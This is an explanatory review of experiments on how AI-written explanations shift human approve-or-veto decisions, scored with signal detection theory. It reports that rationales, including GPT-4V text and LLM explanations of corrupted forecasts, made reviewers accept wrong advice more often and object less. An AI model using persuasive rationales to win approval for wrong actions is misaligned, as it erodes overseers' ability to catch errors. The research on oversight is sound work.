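# How machine-written explanations affect the accuracy of human approval

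## The approve-or-veto decision and how its accuracy is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does and steps in when something is about to go wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge it by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. In the simplest form, a system recommends a decision and a person, the reviewer, accepts or rejects it. Many systems also show an explanation, meaning anything that appears with the recommendation to say why the system made it. Designers hope explanations will help reviewers catch more mistakes. Researchers have tested this many times, and understanding their results requires knowing how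 they score reviewers, because the most obvious score, the share of correct decisions, can rise while reviewers get no better at spotting errors.

Suppose a company runs a defender AI, a system that detects attacks and takes countermeasures. At 2:40 in the morning, the on-call engineer's phone shows a pending action to isolate the invoicing server. Below it is a three-sentence explanation that the server has contacted an address linked to known malware, that an administrator account has logged in from an unusual country, and that the pattern resembles the early stage of a ransomware attack, in which intruders encrypt files and demand payment. If the engineer does nothing for ninety seconds, the system will cut the server off from the network. The company wants this if there is an intruder, but if the administrator is travelling and the address belongs to a new backup provider, invoicing stops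 for no reason.

### Approving an action and vetoing one

Engineers distinguish two ways of including a person in such a process. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for the reviewer to approve it. With a human on the loop, the system announces an action and goes ahead unless the reviewer vetoes it in time. The time allowed for a veto is called the veto window, which is ninety seconds in the engineer's case.

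In practice, the two arrangements differ in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the reviewer is asleep or busy with another alert, the action is blocked under an approval rule and goes ahead under a veto rule. An acceptance under a veto rule can therefore mean that the reviewer agreed after careful thought, agreed after skimming, or never responded, and nobody can tell which from the outcome alone. An expired countdown has the same effect as an approval, but anyone who scores reviewers in a veto system has to decide whether it counts as a judgement.

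Both arrangements fall under what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight, in which a person halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm. They distinguish this from slower work, such as watching a model's error rate over weeks and retraining it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) polices how EU institutions handle personal data. Its 2025 briefing, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, treats this moment as the most consequential, since the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. The EDPS also warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes. Where operators rely heavily on a system's suggestions, it advises organisations to presume that the system is in effect deciding alone.

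According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out in order to intervene. The engineer with the phone clearly has control, but it is much harder to say whether three sentences and ninety seconds provide enough understanding.

They also grade effective oversight by how much it requires of the person. Handover means taking control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means noticing bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means overriding bad outputs while leaving good ones alone, up to the point where the person and system together do better than either would alone. A veto requires synergy, rather than just error detection, if the company also cares about nervous engineers rejecting genuine countermeasures.

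### What the reviewer sees

Experiments have often compared several forms of explanation on one task. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten earlier datasets of people deciding with AI advice, four of which included explanations. In one of the four, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Depending on the group, the screen highlighted telling words, shaded words in a heatmap according to their weight in the model's prediction, or displayed similar reviews as examples. One group saw a heatmap with random shading, which lets researchers check whether the appearance of an explanation alone changes behaviour.

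Other systems write a rationale, which is a prose explanation of their own recommendation, such as the engineer's three sentences. Systems that use several kinds of data can also show what each kind suggests separately, for example one verdict from photographs and another from a specification sheet. A confidence score often appears next to all of these, but it shows only how sure the system is, not why.

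Evidence, unlike a rationale, is information about the case that the reviewer can check without trusting the system's account of it. The login record and the administrator's calendar are evidence. The sentence "an administrator account has logged in from an unusual country" is a rationale, even when it is true. Evidence and rationales tend to appear on the same screen, and a rationale may well point to good evidence, but a reviewer who reads just the sentence learns only what the system reports about the login.

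### Four outcomes and two numbers

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or vetoes it, so there are four possible outcomes. A recommendation is right if it fits the facts (for example, there really was an intruder on the server), which in practice someone establishes later.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct acceptance | False alarm, a needless veto |
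| Recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance, a missed error | Hit, a caught error |

H is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer vetoes, and F is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer vetoes. A perfect reviewer has H at 100% and F at 0%. A reviewer who vetoes 30% of recommendations at random has both at 30%. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer can catch every error by vetoing everything.

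Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking a faint tone out of noise, turns the pair of rates into two quantities that can be interpreted separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI. In this model, each recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. The amount varies from case to case in a bell curve for both right and wrong recommendations, but the curve for wrong ones is centered on a somewhat higher level of suspicion. The reviewer vetoes whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold.

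The distance between the centres of the two curves is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), or discrimination. It describes how well the reviewer tells wrong recommendations from right ones. The position of the threshold is the criterion, c, and it describes a general leaning. With vetoes of wrong recommendations as hits, a higher c means more reluctance to veto. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

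The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that percentage of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is roughly 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is roughly −1.

The formulas for d′ and c can be derived from the two curves. The curve for right recommendations is centered at −d′/2 and the curve for wrong ones at +d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is at c. H, the share of wrong recommendations above the threshold, then satisfies z(H) = d′/2 − c, and F, the share of right recommendations above it, satisfies z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

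A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A reviewer who sees equal numbers of each and has no bias toward approving or vetoing decides correctly about 84% of the time with a d′ of 2, about 69% with a d′ of 1, and about 56% with a d′ of 0.3, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The method's main assumptions are that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. It also breaks down at extreme rates. A reviewer who never vetoes has H and F of zero, where z is minus infinity, so researchers adjust such rates slightly before the calculation. The sign of c depends on what counts as a hit. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit, so in their paper a positive c means a person tends to reject advice, the reverse of the convention here. Anyone comparing c between papers has to check this first.

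### How this relates to "appropriate reliance"

Most researchers in the field use the term "appropriate reliance", usually to mean that people accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure it and finds no agreed method. Ten of the studies score final decisions directly, counting accepted wrong advice as over-reliance and rejected right advice as under-reliance. In the terms above, the over-reliance rate is 100% minus H, and the under-reliance rate is F. Sixteen of the 22 also report plain accuracy.

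Ten other studies in the review first ask people for their own answer, then show the advice, then let them change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scoring. When the person starts wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and refusing to switch is incorrect self-reliance. When the person starts right and the advice is wrong, holding firm is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of the wrong-start cases in which the person switched, and relative self-reliance is the share of the right-start cases in which the person held firm. The best score on each is 1. Cases in which the first answer matches the advice are excluded because it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the system or simply agreed with it.

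This method isolates the influence of the advice, but it seldom fits a veto window. The engineer had no opinion about the invoicing server until the alert arrived, so there is no first answer to compare with the final one. H and F can be calculated from just the reviewer's final decision and what later proved true. Like raw acceptance rates, the two relative measures also change when a reviewer becomes more willing to switch without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Relative AI reliance rises and relative self-reliance falls, so both are needed to see that only the willingness to switch has changed.

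In the data that Berger and colleagues pooled, people whose first answer conflicted with correct advice adopted the advice 34% of the time on average. When the advice was wrong and their first answer was right, they kept their answer 80% of the time. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.4 for telling good advice from bad, along with a strong tendency to keep the first answer. People in these studies were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, although the literature focuses heavily on over-reliance.

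*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the usual definition does not separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. The definition also leads to contradictions. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on the AI too little, yet when researchers sort the errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice. The definition also treats all errors as equal, including those where the person's own judgement was no better than the AI's.

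Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal reasoner who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and always picks the answer with the better expected payoff. A second, constrained version of this reasoner must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did when the two answers differed. The gap between the free and constrained reasoners is reliance loss, the payoff lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained reasoner and the real person is discrimination loss, the payoff lost by following the AI on the wrong occasions. Roughly speaking, a badly placed criterion (c) produces the first and low sensitivity (d′) produces the second, though both losses are measured in payoffs, and c and d′ are calculated without them.

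### The used-car experiment

A recent trial shows how far accuracy and discrimination can diverge. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All had bought or assessed used cars before, but none did so professionally. Each judged 16 real listings from a German website, with photographs, specifications and a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three motor-trade experts had independently determined the correct answers. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

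Half the participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while the other half also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of each group saw a short written explanation with every verdict on their screen, and the other half saw no explanations.

Showing the separate verdicts made people accept right advice more often (74.7% vs. 69.8%) and override wrong advice less often (35.8% vs. 41.9%). Mishra and colleagues do not report d′ or c, but both can be calculated from these four percentages. Without the separate verdicts, H is 41.9% and F is 30.2% (100 minus 69.8), so z(H) is −0.204 and z(F) is −0.519, which gives a d′ of 0.31 and a c of 0.36. With the separate verdicts, z(H) is −0.364 and z(F) is −0.665, which gives a d′ of 0.30 and a c of 0.51.

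People's ability to tell good advice from bad was unchanged at close to zero, and they became more reluctant to override, but accuracy still rose. Out of 1,000 recommendations at this level of reliability, 750 are right and 250 are wrong. The separate verdicts led people to accept about 37 more of the right ones and catch about 15 fewer of the wrong ones, a net gain of about 22 correct decisions, or 2.2 percentage points. Both shifts were statistically significant, but the net gain narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance (p = 0.074). Mishra and colleagues note that a sample of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 3.7 points or more.

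The gain came entirely from the AI being right more often than wrong, and it would have been smaller with a worse system. Each right recommendation adds 4.9 points and each wrong one subtracts 6.1, so the two cancel when the system is right about 55% of the time. Below that, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy, for example from 53.1% to 51.4% with a system that is right 40% of the time. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a worse system. They might not if they noticed how bad it was, but participants here got no feedback on their answers and had little chance to notice.

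A participant who never overrode the AI would have scored 75%, while the best-performing group averaged 66.9%. Across the whole experiment, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions. Only about a third of those overrides corrected a mistake, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Judged by accuracy alone, these reviewers would have done best to accept every AI answer. An interface that nudges them to override less will therefore look like an improvement when measured by average accuracy, as long as the AI is more accurate than they are.

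The table shows that written explanations had a slightly different effect. Its d′ and c values are calculated from the published percentages. The last row compares people who saw neither addition with people who saw both.

| Addition to the screen | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice overridden | d′ | c | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.51 | 2.2 points |
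| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.39 → 0.49 | 2.9 points |
| Both | 67.8% → 77.4% | 43.8% → 35.4% | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.31 → 0.56 | 5.1 points |

With written explanations, people accepted right advice more often by nearly the same margin, but the fall in overrides of wrong advice was small and not significant (p = 0.515). The gain in accuracy passed the study's one-sided test (p = 0.025). The value of d′ rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.35, but the rise is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.1 even assuming independent decisions. The researchers' test of whether explanations affected right and wrong advice differently also found no detectable difference (p ≈ 0.4). Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect. The explanations seem to have made people more likely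 to accept advice. They may also have made people very slightly better at judging it, but a trial of this size cannot settle that.

The last row has the most favorable accuracy figure and the largest rise in c. Mishra and colleagues make the same point without signal detection theory. They plotted the four groups by how often people accepted right advice and how often they overrode wrong advice. If people had agreed with the AI more often whether or not its advice was right, the line from the group with the plainest screen to the group with the fullest would have had a slope of −1. The actual slope was −0.88.

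The researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its photo-based and specification-based verdicts agreed or conflicted. Agreement therefore carried no information about whether the overall verdict was right, but people treated it as a sign that it was. On listings where the two verdicts agreed, showing both verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. In signal detection terms, d′ fell from 0.23 to 0.17 and c rose from 0.43 to 0.76. Accuracy on these listings still rose by 3.8 points. On listings where the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict changed almost nothing, although the researchers had expected it to make people more cautious.

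The reassurance was also hollow because both verdicts came from separate queries to the same model, which could have the same blind spots each time. The engineer could make a similar mistake with the three sentences. One system selected and phrased all three findings (the strange address, the odd login and the ransomware pattern), so they may support one another less than they appear to, and the third may do little more than restate the first two.

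Some features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to a veto. People had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds before deciding, no default decision took effect if they delayed, and nobody lost money on a bad car. Only eight of the listings where the verdicts agreed had wrong advice, as did only eight of those where they conflicted. d′ and c were also calculated from group averages, and averaging over people with different thresholds tends to make d′ look somewhat lower than it is for a typical individual.

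The same general pattern appeared in a very different task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The study counted detecting a theme as a hit, so its c measures readiness to say a theme is present and does not translate directly into vetoes. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation required less evidence before saying yes than people working without AI, and the shift was largest in the group that also got an explanation. Another group received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Its threshold stayed close to that of the unaided group, but its members took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.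 Knowing more about the task improved people's d′ but did not change their c. Expert reviewers may therefore discriminate better while their threshold shifts just as easily.

Each experiment is a single study, and other trials of explanations have had more mixed results. But these two experiments establish that a change in average accuracy is not enough to show whether reviewers have become better judges.

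### When the two kinds of error cost different amounts

A second defect of accuracy, for anyone running a defender AI, is that it treats a wrongly approved action and a wrongly vetoed one as equally bad. In signal detection theory, the best criterion depends on the consequences of each outcome. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the ideal threshold as the one that maximises expected payoff. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that someone working with an automatic detector should shift that threshold according to the detector's output, and be more willing to believe there is a threat after an alarm. A higher c is therefore not in itself a fault, because it is sensible to lean towards a system that is usually right, up to a point that depends on the consequences of each outcome.

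If A is the harm from approving a wrong action and V is the harm from vetoing a right one, the reviewer should veto when the probability that the recommendation is wrong exceeds V / (A + V). When the two errors are equally harmful, this threshold is 50%. With a system that is right 75% of the time, the reviewer starts at a 25% chance of error and should veto only if the evidence raises that chance above 50%. If a wrong approval is nine times as harmful as a wrong veto, the threshold drops to 10%. The same reviewer should then veto by default and approve only if the evidence lowers the chance of error below 10%.

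The relative harm of the two kinds of mistake can change whether the used-car interface is an improvement. Showing the separate verdicts led to about 37 fewer needless vetoes per 1,000 recommendations but let through about 15 more errors. That is a good trade if both mistakes are equally harmful, but a bad one if a wrong approval does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless veto. This break-even ratio rises steeply with the system's reliability. If the system were right 99% of the time and people behaved the same way, the ratio would be about 80.

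How much evidence the engineer should require before cutting off a server depends on the server, because a wrong decision does more harm on some than on others. Cutting off a machine that developers use for testing does almost no harm if the alarm is false, while ignoring a true alarm there could give an intruder a way into everything else. Cutting off a hospital's patient records on a false alarm could be worse than leaving a real intruder in place for another ten minutes while somebody checks. The same three-sentence explanation might accompany either action, and an engineer who requires the same evidence for both has set the criterion wrongly for at least one of them.

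## What trials found when explanations were added to recommendations

In early trials, people spotted fake hotel reviews, predicted loan defaults and assessed medical risks more accurately with an AI that gave reasons than they did alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed eight of these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that in each one, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study of fake reviews, people got 51.1% right on their own, the AI got 87.0% right, and people with the AI's help got 74.6%. As in the used-car trial, anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score.

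Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the people using it. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts.

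In every condition, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant gain over the confidence score. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out on average.

In a pilot with 150 people and 50 beer reviews, highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer improved accuracy slightly when the answer was right and reduced it when the answer was wrong. Also highlighting words that supported the other answer weakened this effect, presumably because people then considered the alternative, but overall accuracy was higher with the one-sided highlights. For the main study, the researchers built an explanation that supported only the AI's answer when the AI was confident and both answers when it was not. It didn't significantly improve accuracy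 either.

### The two meta-analyses

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of many experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that people did better with an explained recommendation than with no AI. They found no gain from adding an explanation to a recommendation, so the improvement seems to have come from the recommendation itself.

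*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. Combinations lost accuracy or quality in tasks where people had to make a decision and did better in tasks that involved creating something. They gained when people alone were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better.

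Both analyses pooled overall performance, so they cannot show whether an explanation either has no effect or helps when the advice is right and hurts equally when it is wrong.

### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation and reported results separately for right and wrong AI advice. They asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether the skin mark in each of 12 photographs was melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. For every participant, the AI was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. Participants judged each photograph twice, once with the AI's prediction and once without it.

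*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a new title. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary by the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), gives the same main figures for the published version, rounded to whole numbers.

One group saw only the prediction and a confidence score. A second also saw a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the prediction, and a third saw similar photographs with the same label. The fourth read an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. GPT-4V was giving reasons for a prediction that a separate image classifier had already made. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each kind of help raised or lowered people's accuracy compared with working unaided.

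| Shown with the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each photograph had only two possible answers, so anyone who got one wrong when the AI was wrong had given the same answer as the AI. The third column therefore directly measures added over-reliance. The prediction alone raised over-reliance by 14.6 points, and the prediction with text raised it by 21.1.

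Text explanations also produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, because the AI was right on five photographs out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. With these effects, text lowers average accuracy if the AI is right less than about 58% of the time. At the AI's accuracy in the trial, adding text to 1,000 recommendations would lead people to accept about 40 more correct ones and miss about 11 more errors. If a missed error does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection, the text does more harm than good, even though average accuracy went up.

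The 58% figure is rough. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Xu and colleagues estimated the extra loss from text on wrong advice at 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. If the gain on right advice stays at 4.8 points, the break-even accuracy would be 50% at that estimate and 66% at the upper end of the interval. At the lower end, text would help overall at almost any AI accuracy. The calculation also assumes that people would treat a much worse AI in the same way. The differences in overall accuracy among the four kinds of help were not statistically significant.

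Most of the improvement with the AI came from fewer false alarms, as accuracy on harmless moles rose by about 11 points. The photographs were evenly split between moles and melanomas, so the overall gain of about 6 points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about 1 point.

### Text that persuaded even when it was poor

Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness, but their agreement was only fair to moderate, so the division between good and bad explanations is imprecise. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people who read text gained 11.7 points more than those who saw a heatmap and 9.2 points more than those who saw similar photographs. Text moved people towards the AI's answer whether or not it gave much of a reason. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News report on the published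 study, adds that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

GPT-4V rarely cited features that were not in the photograph. More often, it cited textbook warning signs that the mark showed only partly or unclearly. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, and this mole did look abnormal, so a lay reader had little reason to object. When the AI was wrong, text explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

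### Physicians

The second half of the study gave 153 primary care physicians, with six years of practice on average, a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of four main skin conditions mixed with 30 others. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases without the AI, and its help raised that by 21.5 percentage points.

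Physicians gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from the prediction with a text explanation (17.7 points), the reverse of the lay result, although this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.268). Wrong predictions barely changed physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protects physicians because they check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion.

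That may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. A physician who would have misdiagnosed a photograph anyway is no less accurate after copying the AI's wrong diagnosis. If physicians did about as badly on the photographs the AI got wrong as they did overall, they would have misdiagnosed nearly nine in ten of them anyway. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test, since it would distinguish those who resisted bad advice from those who followed it but would have been wrong without it.

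Xu and colleagues also gave the same task to 320 medical students, and found more deference among them than among the physicians (p = 0.037). This comparison controls for the difficulty of the task, which the comparison with lay people does not. But the study's measure of deference partly reflects skill, because it counts as deferential anyone who got answers right only when the AI was right. Someone who could not diagnose the two or three photographs that came with wrong advice would count as deferential without having followed the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate unaided, at 65.8% correct against 72.5% for the rest.

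Physicians' confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they read the text explanations (0.49, against 0.08 without the AI). This could be useful even without a gain in accuracy, because a physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can ask for a second opinion on those.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the lay people and half of the physicians judged each photograph on their own, then saw the AI's prediction and judged again. The other half of each group saw the prediction from the start, then judged again with it hidden. Once both halves had finished, their accuracy did not differ significantly among either lay people (p = 0.650) or physicians (p = 0.572).

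The share of lay people who counted as deferential was 8.4 points higher among those who saw the AI's answer first, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. The largest rise among physicians was 19 points, in the group that read text explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' defense against deferring to the AI, and the lead author describes the deference there as particularly strong. However, the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of explanation and order, so each combination had about 19 people, and a 19-point rise represents fewer than four of them. The result fits the idea that people anchor on the first answer they see, and it deserves a larger trial. The question matters in practice for a defender AI because an alert always puts the system's answer first.

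### Language models that explain their own predictions

In the dermatology study, one system made the decision and another wrote the text. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a single model doing both, so the text was a rationale in the strict sense. OpenAI's GPT-4o used a short table of facts to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. It was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and prompt. The 320 participants saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. After each of their 20 decisions, they learned whether they had been right.

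The researchers had predicted, before collecting data, that accuracy would fall as the text became more persuasive, but accuracy didn't change significantly (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they read a rationale. The increase was clearest for the neutral style (p = 0.03), borderline for the persuasive one, and smaller for the extreme one, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off.

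An unplanned later analysis split the decisions by whether the AI was right. Much of the rise in agreement came from cases where it was wrong, and in some conditions agreement with wrong predictions rose by more than agreement with right ones. With an AI that is right about 70% of the time, accuracy stays exactly the same only if agreement with wrong advice rises more than twice as much as agreement with right advice. So either the explanations did considerable damage or they produced a gain in accuracy too small to detect. An unplanned analysis is not enough to tell which. Its results are consistent with the dermatology trial, even though participants here received constant feedback, which should have helped them notice when the AI was unreliable.

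The extreme rationales also slowed people down. Timing started only when the full text was on the screen, so the delay did not include the time the text took to appear.

Some systems now display a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a language model writes before it answers. *Explaining Too Much?* gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems with either an answer alone, a full trace before the answer, or a summary of the trace beside the answer. People with the summary solved the problems no better than people who saw only the answer, but trusted the system more and enjoyed using it more.

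### An experiment without people

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran five experiments in which language models stood in for human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made all 2,730 judgments about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, sometimes with a written explanation from one of the same two models. The explanations had scored highly for quality in earlier work, and the experiments tested whether they were also useful.

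In four of the experiments, judges had to estimate how far off a forecast was or predict how it would change if the inputs changed. Text explanations made no significant difference in any of them. The largest gain was 4.6 percentage points, on predicting the effect of changed inputs (53.3% to 57.9%), and in one experiment accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The margins of error were wide enough that a moderate benefit is still possible.

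One experiment included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week. The judges' average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase was statistically significant for the right explanation (p = 0.002) and fell just short of significance for the wrong one (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ detectably between the two explanations. Lukassen and colleagues infer that the presence of an explanation raised confidence more than its content did.

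The fifth experiment is closest to a reviewer's task. The researchers corrupted the inputs of some forecasts, which made those forecasts badly wrong, and asked the judges to mark each forecast as reliable or unreliable. The judges flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts when they saw no explanations, but only 15% when they did. The explanations accurately described the corrupted numbers and made them sound sensible.

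The rate at which judges wrongly flagged sound forecasts also fell, from 5.0% to 1.7%. In signal detection terms, the judges were about as good at telling good forecasts from bad ones with text as without it (d′ was about 1.1 in both cases), but they became more reluctant to object to any forecast (c rose from 1.08 to 1.58). The estimate of d′ is shaky because it depends on only ten false alarms in total, but the pattern matches what Mishra and colleagues found with used-car buyers when they showed separate verdicts.

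Lukassen and colleagues say that their model judges are no substitute for people. They suspect that fluent text would sway people more easily than it swayed the models, but they did not test this. Their results are best treated as a prediction for a human trial to test.

### Trials in which acceptance did not rise

Explanations do not always make people more likely to agree with an AI. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds from 12 photographs. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. The AI was right on seven of the photographs. Depending on the group, participants saw no explanation, a map of the pixels that had influenced the AI, two similar bird photographs, or both the map and the photographs.

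The second column of the table shows how often people adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer, and the third shows how often they adopted wrong advice after a correct first answer. The d′ values are calculated from these averages.

| Explanation | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 11.2% | 1.0 | 66.9% |
| Highlighted pixels | 33.1% | 16.3% | 0.5 | 65.5% |
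| Similar photographs | 49.0% | 20.7% | 0.8 | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 27.3% | 0.6 | 63.4% |

Highlighted pixels did not increase acceptance overall. People adopted right advice somewhat less often and wrong advice somewhat more often, but both differences could be due to chance. Similar photographs did make people more accepting, especially when combined with highlights. With both, adoption of wrong advice more than doubled, a difference of about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. In a second task, Casolin and colleagues found that the photographs seemed to help people understand the AI's predictions, but this apparently did not protect them from its mistakes.

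Casolin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that used the same scoring. It also found no significant change in how well people resisted wrong advice. Unlike the bird trial, it found that highlighted features made people more likely to adopt correct advice.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, offer one account of why results vary so much. They asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, and showed about half of them how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with following wrong advice more often. The total effect depends on which of these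 opposing effects is stronger. The researchers measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment, so they can show that these attitudes accompanied over-reliance but not that they caused it. They found no comparable effects when the AI's advice was right.

The errors in that experiment were also unusual. The AI was 98% accurate on its test data, so the researchers altered some inputs to produce clear mistakes that people had a chance of noticing. These were probably easier to catch than the mistakes a good system makes on its own.

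### How far the pattern extends

The evidence that explanations increase agreement with right and wrong advice alike is strongest for lay people reading prose. The dermatology trial found this effect, as did the income and exam trial, though its analysis of right versus wrong advice was weaker. Written explanations in Mishra and colleagues' used-car trial had a similar but weaker effect. Heatmaps and highlights are less predictable. They moved people in both directions in the pilot with beer reviews, had little effect on judgments of moles, and did not raise acceptance of right advice in the bird trial. Compared with the prediction alone, showing similar examples increased agreement with wrong advice by 2.4 points in the dermatology trial and 9.5 points in the bird trial. In other trials, explanations helped people catch errors, mostly when they made the answer quick to check.

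The evidence on specialists is less clear. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists who saw text and marked image regions trusted the AI more and were more confident in their diagnoses than with a conventional AI. But trust and confidence can rise on wrong diagnoses as easily as on right ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, is more encouraging because 23 of the 34 studies that looked at decision-making reported a positive effect. However, the review counts positive and negative studies without measuring the size of the effects, and a study in which clinicians simply agreed more often with an accurate AI could count as a success. Only six of the studies looked at safety, with two positive and two negative results.

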